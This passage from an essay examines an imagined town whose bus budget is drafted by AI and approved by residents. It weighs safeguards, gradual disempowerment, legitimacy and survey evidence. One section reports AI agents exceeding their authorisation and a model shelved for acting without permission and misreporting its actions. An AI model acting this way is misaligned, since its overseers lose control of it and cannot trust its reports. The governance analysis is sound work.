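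Alternatively, large changes could go back to the voters. The budget might let the bus company move a departure by ten minutes but require a new vote before it dropped a route. Somebody still has to decide how large a change must be to need a vote, and if that threshold is too low, residents will face so many small votes that most of them stop taking part.

Courts can check whether a rule stays within the law behind it. Ascher explains that American judges often check a department's reasons closely for factual and logical errors. According to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), former federal officials warn that courts may overturn actions associated with the government's use of AI in rulemaking. But judges mostly see the written explanation, and a language model can write a convincing one for a number that nobody reasoned about. A lawsuit is also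 slow and expensive, and a judge would have trouble finding that 12 passengers fell outside the meaning of "adequate".

With no human author to ask, a court might look at the material voters were given. California courts already consult the official voter guide when a ballot measure is ambiguous. If the drafting system also wrote the leaflet, it could influence how its budget is interpreted long after the vote, which is another reason to have someone else write the leaflet. The town should also not let officials settle disputes by asking the system what it meant, because its answer would be a new text that residents had never approved.

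### Would the barriers hold against a more capable system?

A fingerprint exposes a changed text no matter who changed it, provided that someone checks the text against the fingerprint. Access limits are less certain because they depend on people configuring software correctly and on the system staying within its task.

In 2026 AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks with little supervision, repeatedly went beyond what their developers had authorised. In September OpenAI dropped the planned release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns, CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the two main reasons were that the model would push ahead with a task without asking the user's permission and that it wasn't always honest about what it had done.

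A program that can only write one file is much less risky than such an agent. But the town may want its drafting system to look up diesel prices or email the bus company with a question, and each of these abilities makes it more like an agent. OpenAI's head of safety systems told Mint that there is a trade-off between staying within scope and persisting when a task gets difficult. A town frustrated with a cautious system might loosen its limits. At the least, the town should keep its own record of what the system opens and sends, on a computer the system can't reach, instead of relying on the system's reports.

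A drafting system with no tools can still influence people through its text. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) uses mathematics to examine an AI that can only advise a person. The person's reliance on the advice can grow over time, so a safety check made only at the start may not hold later. The AI may also have an incentive to encourage that reliance.

The bus town could come to rely more on the system even if nobody encouraged it. With two thousand people reading the draft, there was an 86 per cent chance that at least one would notice the problem with clause 9. If the budgets cause no trouble and a tenth of the remaining readers give up each year, about 700 will be left after ten years, and the chance will fall to 50 per cent. This could happen with all the barriers still in place and no change in the system.

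### Institutional roles and gradual disempowerment

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler is optimistic that people can stay in charge of very capable systems by giving those systems separate, opposed roles. He argues that a system with a bounded task, such as finishing a job on time and within a budget, has no reason to gather power, because it succeeds by using fewer resources. Greater capability would help, in his view, since critics and monitors would improve along with planners. He accepts that a system might deceive people or exploit flaws in its instructions, but regards these as engineering and governance problems that don't follow from capability itself.

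*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that can arise even if no AI seeks power or breaks a rule. The paper argues that states serve people reasonably well because people influence them deliberately, for example by voting, and because states depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials and so have to keep them fairly content. Kulveit and colleagues think the state's dependence on people may matter more than deliberate influence, although it is harder to see because no state has ever done without it. Their closest example is states that live on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

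If AI systems do most of the work and produce most of the tax revenue, governments depend less on their citizens. Elections might continue while politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says. Checking the answers might require still more AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect that citizens could keep voting for what they want while their votes no longer influenced the important decisions.

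In the bus town, the drivers can strike, and a clerk who thinks a cut is cruel can refuse to process it or ring the newspaper. If software does both jobs, the council needs only the residents' yes votes. The approval vote protects residents' deliberate influence better than the arrangements Kulveit and colleagues discuss, in which politicians make the decisions. But residents would lose the informal influence they had as drivers and clerks, and fingerprints and certificates would not restore it.

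Drexler and Kulveit's group are partly answering different questions. Separate roles could stop a drafting system from spending money or altering the register, but residents could still lose influence if they stopped exercising their own role. The two do disagree about whether the people who choose among plans can keep choosing well. Drexler would give them AI advisers, which could work at a space agency, where managers know enough engineering to tell when an adviser is wrong. Residents who have never drawn up a bus budget would be less able to tell.

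The argument about gradual disempowerment rests on reasoning and historical comparison, and no country has gone through the process it describes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The scenarios are also more convincing in some settings than in others, because Kulveit and colleagues rely heavily on competition, in which whoever keeps humans involved falls behind. A country might well feel this pressure over defence. A town that takes six weeks to approve its bus budget has no rival that will overtake it, so approval votes could survive there much longer.

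### More drafts than anyone can read

At three minutes a page, a resident needs 18 minutes to read a six-page draft, slightly less than the 20 minutes the general counsel needs to produce a rule with Gemini. But a resident might have only two hours a week for town business, enough to read six drafts, while one copy of the system running day and night could write 504 that week. The general counsel told colleagues, "We're flooding the zone," and seemed to welcome the volume.

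Buterin describes the same problem in DAOs, where he says voters face thousands of proposals in fields they know little about. Members usually delegate their votes, but he thinks this leaves them with little further influence, so he prefers personal voting agents. According to Traders Union, he also warns that letting AI become the government "leads to slop when AI is weak" and becomes far more dangerous once AI is strong.

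*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how an overload like this could make itself worse. People give their attention to issues that cause outrage and neglect duller ones with larger consequences. In the bus town, residents might argue for a month about the colour of the new buses and approve the ten-year lease with little discussion. Their deliberation then looks inefficient, so institutions delegate more to AI, and people get worse at judging what the AI does.

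At a government AI summit in January 2026, Justin Ubert, a technology official at the Department of Transportation, said that many see humans as a "choke point" for AI. According to ProPublica, he predicted that people would eventually just monitor "AI-to-AI interactions".

The town could cap the number of measures, perhaps at ten a year, and let residents choose the subjects. A cap would make the system's speed harmless, because the system could check ten drafts instead of writing another five hundred. The cap would also delay some useful changes, and the council might be tempted to pass them as details that needed no vote.

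### Could the town stop using it?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes dependence from permanent disempowerment. People often delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules later. They are permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes control as humanity's ability to set and reset its goals, and notes that people can lose it through many small delegations, each of which made sense at the time.

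By this standard, the residents remain in control if they could vote in March to switch the drafting system off and still have a workable budget by November. That depends on whether anyone in the town can still write one. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop investing in a skill once they think AI will take it over, possibly before the AI is good enough to do so. The town might not replace its budget officer when she retires, and a student choosing a career might avoid legislative drafting. This loss of skill is still a prediction, because no government has drafted with AI for long enough to show an effect.

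Losing the skill would weaken other protections too. Residents who file a rival budget need someone who can tell whether it balances, and the town would have even less power to bargain with its vendor. People who had never written a clause would find it harder to notice what a clause left out.

Keeping the skill of drafting without AI costs money, and in most years it will look like waste. The town could pay two people to keep drafting, and have them write one of its ten measures each year without AI. Every few years they could write the whole budget with the system switched off. If they couldn't finish by 1 September, the town would find out while it still had last year's budget to fall back on.

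## Does citizens' approval make an AI-drafted law legitimate?

Suppose the bus town's safeguards all work. The fingerprints match, and most residents prefer the drafting system's budget to the default and to both rival budgets. Under that budget, the night nurse loses her 11.40 bus. She can see that the town followed its own rules, but she may still wonder why she should accept a budget that a machine wrote and her neighbours approved.

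Philosophers who call a law legitimate usually mean that it has a rightful claim on people, including those who voted against it. Social scientists more often measure whether people see it as rightful, and *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) likewise treats legitimacy as recognition by the public. A law can be legitimate in one sense but not the other. Residents might accept a rigged vote without knowing it was rigged, or reject a fair one because they distrust computers.

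### The argument from consent

Citizens already vote on texts that officials, lawyers and lobbyists write. The Irish government drafted the abortion amendment of 2018, and few people would say that this makes it less binding. Two people who sign a lease are bound by it whether a solicitor wrote it or they found it online. Rousseau held that a law's authority comes from the people's consent, and even his wise lawgiver has no right to legislate. If authority does come from consent, it doesn't depend on how brilliant the drafter is or whether the drafter is a machine. By this standard, the bus town's budget has more authority than Porto Alegre's water-meter law, which residents never voted on.

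Unlike someone who signs a lease, the nurse didn't sign anything, so she needs another reason to accept the result. The usual reason is that the procedure was fair. Lazar and Manuali (2024) give this reason in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, although they oppose using AI in formal decisions. They write that everyone can understand a majority vote, so people who have watched one and lost have a strong reason to accept the outcome. They add that this reason is not decisive, especially for people in a minority that keeps losing. Night workers in a town of commuters may be such a minority.

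Consent also depends on what people knew and what else they could choose. A lease doesn't bind a tenant who signed it because of a lie or a threat. Residents who approved clause 9 without realising that it affected the minibus, or who voted yes only because a no would have stopped all the buses, gave weak consent. But human drafters cause the same problems. Oregon's school officials, for example, got bigger budgets from voters who feared closures. Someone who thinks approval is enough can therefore insist on an informed vote and a tolerable default, and still say that it doesn't matter who wrote the text.

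### Keeping language models out of decisions

Lazar and Manuali used six democratic values to judge projects in which language models summarise opinions, combine them, stand in for voters or run discussions. They don't discuss the bus town, but the last column of the table applies the same values to it.

| Value | What it means | In the bus town |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Citizens have an equal say over the use of power | Votes count equally, but comments may not |
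| Authorisation | Citizens permit and control what others do in their name | The approval vote gives or refuses permission |
| Participation | Taking part in politics is good in itself | Most residents comment and vote but don't draft |
| Conciliation | Opponents find compromises, and losers accept the result | Losers can check the count, but not how the system chose its compromise |
| Transformation | People change their minds by dealing with those who disagree | Only if residents argue with each other before the vote |
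| Collective intelligence | Decisions draw on what many people know | The system may miss a rare but important comment |

Lazar and Manuali object mainly to using language models for conciliation, which means settling conflicts of interest. Anyone can check the calculation when a town combines residents' rankings by a fixed rule, but there is no such rule to check when a language model writes a compromise. A second run might produce a different text, and nobody can rule out that someone steered the first one with hidden instructions. The people who lose from the compromise then have little reason to accept it. Lazar and Manuali conclude that language models are the wrong tool for this task and that a majority vote, with constitutional protection for minorities and basic rights, is a much better one.

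The bus town does settle the matter by majority vote, but Lazar and Manuali also doubt that asking people to ratify a model's output is enough, because those people might have preferred a different output. The spending example had the same problem, since any budget from 20 to 80 would pass. The objection is much weaker when the ballot includes rival budgets, because residents have turned down real alternatives.

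A town clerk's reasoning is hard to inspect too. Lazar and Manuali expect more from a machine, partly because a person can be accountable for mistakes and partly because different people's biases tend to cancel out. One model can handle far more cases than any person, so its biases spread further. If a thousand towns used the same model, a slight preference for commuter routes could end evening buses in all of them. But this argument is about many towns taken together, and in a single town that has had the same clerk for thirty years, nothing cancels out the clerk's biases.

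Lazar and Manuali also doubt that democracies need the help. They argue that open political debate already produces plenty of proposals, and that whether a compromise succeeds depends on what the opposing sides stand to gain or lose. Participants in the experiments, like jurors, had little at stake. Lazar and Manuali suspect that in a real conflict, people would soon associate AI-written compromises with one party or another, as they do with any other proposal. They may be right that democracies have enough ideas, but a town with many ideas for its buses can still lack people with the time to turn them into a balanced budget.

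Lazar and Manuali would prefer to use language models in the *informal public sphere*, the conversations and media through which citizens form opinions and hold leaders to account. For example, models could simplify or translate official information, or reorder social media feeds to discourage extremism. The two don't trust today's models with these tasks either, but think developers could train and test models to do them. In the bus town, residents would use AI to understand and argue about the accounts, and the council's staff would write the budget. Lazar and Manuali accept that this boundary is hard to enforce. A resident could still ask a chatbot for a rival budget, collect signatures and put the AI's text on the ballot.

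### Making proposals and giving reasons

Some objections would apply even if the draft were perfect. Self-government arguably includes raising problems, proposing solutions and giving one another reasons, and a final yes-or-no vote can't replace these. Lazar and Manuali value participation for its own sake, and they think original proposals come from people who are active in public life. A resident who campaigns for the late bus might learn that the hospital could change its shift times, and start asking for that instead. If the AI drafted a good budget every September, she might never start the campaign.

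But most residents of an ordinary town have never drafted a rule either. They choose councillors every few years, which gives them less control over a particular budget than an approval vote would. A defender of the objection can reply that somebody in the ordinary town drafts the rules, and that any resident can stand for the council or apply to be the clerk. Residents of the bus town would lose that way of taking part in government, but they could keep the right to propose, as long as ordinary residents can realistically get a rival budget onto the ballot.

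Reasons are harder to preserve when an AI drafts the law. A councillor who thinks the evening route costs too much can defend that view at a public meeting, and may change her mind when the nurse answers her. A drafting system can also answer questions, but the reason it gives for a cut may be unrelated to why it proposed the cut.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* argues that rules which govern people need three things: public authorship, reasons that ordinary people can understand, and a review that can change the result. Without them, it argues, the procedures become a formality. Plenty of consultations run entirely by people would fail this test. The bus town would do better than those consultations if residents set the system's standing instructions and could send a draft back.

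### Deliberation and organisation

Deliberative democrats think an approval vote comes too late to give a law most of its legitimacy. Weinberg explains that in this tradition legitimacy comes from the quality of the reasoning behind a decision, and adding up preferences is not enough. To reason well together, people need relevant information, a roughly equal chance to speak, and a willingness to change their minds. Small assemblies can provide these conditions for a few people, while referendums include everyone but involve little discussion.

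AI might reduce that trade-off. The political theorist Hélène Landemore has suggested that it could help run so many successive assemblies that a large part of the population would take part. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* also proposes letting people outside an assembly follow its expert hearings and debates and interact with it. According to the paper, this should make citizens feel greater ownership of the recommendations, though it presents this as a goal, not a finding.

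On this view, how people reasoned beforehand matters more than who writes the final text. A vote on an AI draft after months of good discussion might make a law legitimate, while a rushed referendum on a lawyer's draft would not. The drafting system could still spoil the discussion by misreporting it. Weinberg imagines a consultation on healthcare in which people split over whether to fund rural clinics or urban hospitals, and an AI summary reports broad agreement on "expanding healthcare infrastructure". A law based on that summary would rest on a consensus that never existed, even if voters approved it.

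Other political scientists think research on AI and democracy focuses too much on assemblies and too little on lasting groups such as parties, unions and churches. They argue that people mostly form their political views in such groups and have interests they can't set aside when they join an assembly. Losing sides accept defeat because they expect to bargain again and perhaps win next time. An assembly that meets for five weekends and then disbands can't give them that expectation.

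ISAIAH, a multi-faith organisation in Minnesota, shows what a lasting group can do. Its members include Muslim centres, churches, rural residents and childcare workers. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, many of its progressive Christians were furious, while its Muslim coalition and some rural members supported the ruling. The leaders had been meeting for hours every month to work through their differences, and they kept the coalition together. The following year it helped to pass a large package of social legislation, despite a one-vote majority in the state senate. A well-written group statement could not have done this for ISAIAH's members, though the account comes largely from the organisation's former director.

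This doesn't mean towns should leave everything to organisations. Organisations can exclude people, and in Weimar Germany some civic associations helped the Nazis to power. The minibus passengers may have no organisation, so a random sample or a careful AI summary might serve them better than negotiations between a union and the chamber of commerce. A town could use AI this way and still let the hospital workers' union argue over the draft and file a rival one.

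### Altman's two futures

In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, Altman worries that approval votes could destabilise a country. He contrasts "automated plebiscites", in which AI produces a stream of initiatives and campaigns for them, with "augmented deliberation", in which AI improves public reasoning.

He illustrates the first with an invented story. In 2029, an AI system financed by hidden backers drafts a citizens' initiative for mass deportation in a large European country. It directs the signature drive and fills online forums with posts from fake accounts posing as mothers and retired soldiers. The measure passes with 58 per cent of the vote, and a constitutional crisis and violent protests follow.

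Altman's real cases are different. In Slovakia, a fake recording of a candidate discussing vote-rigging circulated days before the 2023 election, but that was a campaign trick in an election of representatives. Hungary's government organised its non-binding 2025 consultation on Ukraine's membership of the EU within weeks and used the result to support its veto. In both Hungary and Qatar, the government, rather than citizens, called the vote, and Altman doesn't show that AI drafted the question.

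He also argues that citizens' initiatives can act as a "safety valve" for public anger where civil society is strong, and that AI weakens the conditions these initiatives need. He supports the safety-valve claim partly with an article of his own that had not yet appeared and an unpublished manuscript, which other researchers have had little chance to check.

Most of the harm in the 2029 story comes from the campaign. The fake mothers and soldiers would have been just as deceptive if a lawyer had drafted the initiative. AI drafting matters mainly because it would let more groups attempt the same thing. The story also raises a problem for the argument from consent, because the migrants facing deportation had no vote. Even a 58 per cent majority won by an honest campaign could not consent on their behalf, and a better draft would not help them. This is why Lazar and Manuali attach constitutional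 limits to majority rule.

To reach the better future, Altman proposes a waiting period before votes, labels on AI-made political content, penalties for fake campaigns and independent audits. He concedes that newer AI models can remove such labels. He also wants publicly funded tools that summarise ballot measures in plain language, although he warns that AI summaries can make voters feel informed when they are not.

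### Whom can voters blame?

When a council passes a bad budget, residents can vote against the councillors. But if residents themselves approved the budget after AI drafted it, the council can blame the voters, the vendor can blame the clerk's instructions, and the clerk can blame the comments. Altman asks whom people should hold accountable when a decisive argument comes from AI, but doesn't answer.

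Referendums on human drafts have some of this problem too, since voters can't remove themselves from office. But a human draft usually has a sponsor who wanted it to pass. The bus town could give the system's draft a sponsor by requiring a named councillor to adopt it before it goes on the ballot, as Athenian decrees named their proposer. She would answer for clause 9 even though she hadn't written it, which would give her a reason to read it.

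A sponsor can't answer for everything. If the vendor had secretly favoured one version of the model, the councillor might have had no way to know. The town would need a contract that made the vendor liable for that.

### Whose intention would a court read?

When a law is unclear, courts often ask what the lawmakers meant. Altman asks how anyone can debate the intent of a law that an algorithm drafted. Intent is partly a useful fiction even with ordinary laws, because staff write much of the text and legislators pass it for different reasons or without reading every clause. A court can still attribute an intention to the body that passed the law. In an approval vote that body is the electorate, so the drafting system doesn't need to have meant anything.

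It is hard to find evidence of what the voters meant. Suppose a wheelchair user who has to pay for the minibus takes the town to court over clause 9. She will lose if the judge goes by the ordinary meaning of "scheduled services", but win if the judge goes by the statement "Pass holders will travel free" in a leaflet for voters. She would probably also win if the judge looked at an instruction to the system to put residents with no other transport first.

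A judge in Porto Alegre might find no evidence of what the city council meant by "adequate" security for a water meter. ChatGPT added that condition, and perhaps no one on the council had a specific meaning in mind when they approved it.

The town could reduce the problem by deciding before the vote which documents a court should consult. It could also say that unclear clauses count in favour of the resident, much as courts in many countries read an unclear contract term against the party that wrote it. That rule would protect the minibus passengers, but it might commit the town to costs nobody had budgeted for.

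### What the public says

The Collective Intelligence Project, which studies how the public can help govern AI, surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries. When it asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, 49.7 per cent chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide. Only 3.7 per cent wanted an AI to decide for them, and 8.4 per cent wanted another person to do so.

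Respondents were wary of AI in lawmaking. Even assuming that AI decides more accurately than people, 65.8 per cent said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. Some 38 per cent would use it to find common ground whenever that might be useful, but only 13.5 per cent would make that common ground the basis for new policies or rules. The reported results don't include a question about an AI draft that becomes law only if citizens approve it. People might have answered that question differently, since the AI would write the rules but not decide them. The sample was also young and online, with 67 per cent under 35, and according to the project it is not representative of any country.

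In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) had 589 Americans rate various uses of AI from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). "Allowing AI to draft new political policies" scored 2.62, well below the neutral score of 4 and about the same as letting AI judge small claims. About 65 per cent of those who rated it said that it reduces accountability, and 29 per cent thought that it benefits someone.

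Each person rated only 12 uses, so roughly 70 people would have judged this one. The wording doesn't specify who would approve the policies, so some may have pictured a machine making law by itself, while others pictured a clerk using ChatGPT. People with more experience of AI tended to be more accepting in general, but the survey can't show whether the experience caused this.

The experiment most similar to the bus town took place in April 2019, before ChatGPT was released. Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, showed 572 members of a German online panel the same European Union budget. They told some that politicians had decided it, others that an AI system had, and the rest that an AI system had suggested it and politicians had passed it. They presented the AI versions as hypothetical, and respondents rated the process and the result on five-point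 scales. The table shows how the AI versions compared with politicians deciding alone.

| What respondents judged | AI decides alone | AI suggests, politicians pass |
|---|---|---|
| Whether citizens could take part and have influence | 0.49 lower | 0.26 lower |
| Whether the process was fair and appropriate | 0.35 lower | No clear difference |
| Whether it would achieve the budget's goals | 0.22 lower | No clear difference |
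| Whether they accepted the decision | 0.35 lower | No clear difference |

Because the budget was identical, the differences must come from how people thought the EU had decided it. Human approval removed most of the objection to AI, but people still thought the process gave citizens less of a say than when politicians decided alone. Politicians alone also scored low on that question, averaging 1.9 out of 5. A citizens' vote might have scored higher than any of the three versions, but Starke and Lünich didn't test one. Their respondents were unpaid volunteers, and nearly 60 per cent had a university-level education. In 2019, few of them could have seen an AI write a convincing page of text.

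People who lose a vote may also accept the result more readily if they understand why others wanted it. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviewer collects people's experiences of an issue and an interactive display shows those experiences beside predicted support for a policy. In a randomised experiment, all 181 participants faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Using the display increased the perceived legitimacy of the process, as well as participants' trust and their understanding of others' views.

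The nurse in the bus town might resent the vote less after hearing from a patient who had been missing appointments because there was no morning bus. But a display like this could make people more willing to accept unfair decisions as well as fair ones. The town would do better to show it before the vote, when residents who hear about the nurse walking home at midnight can still choose a budget that keeps the 11.40 bus.
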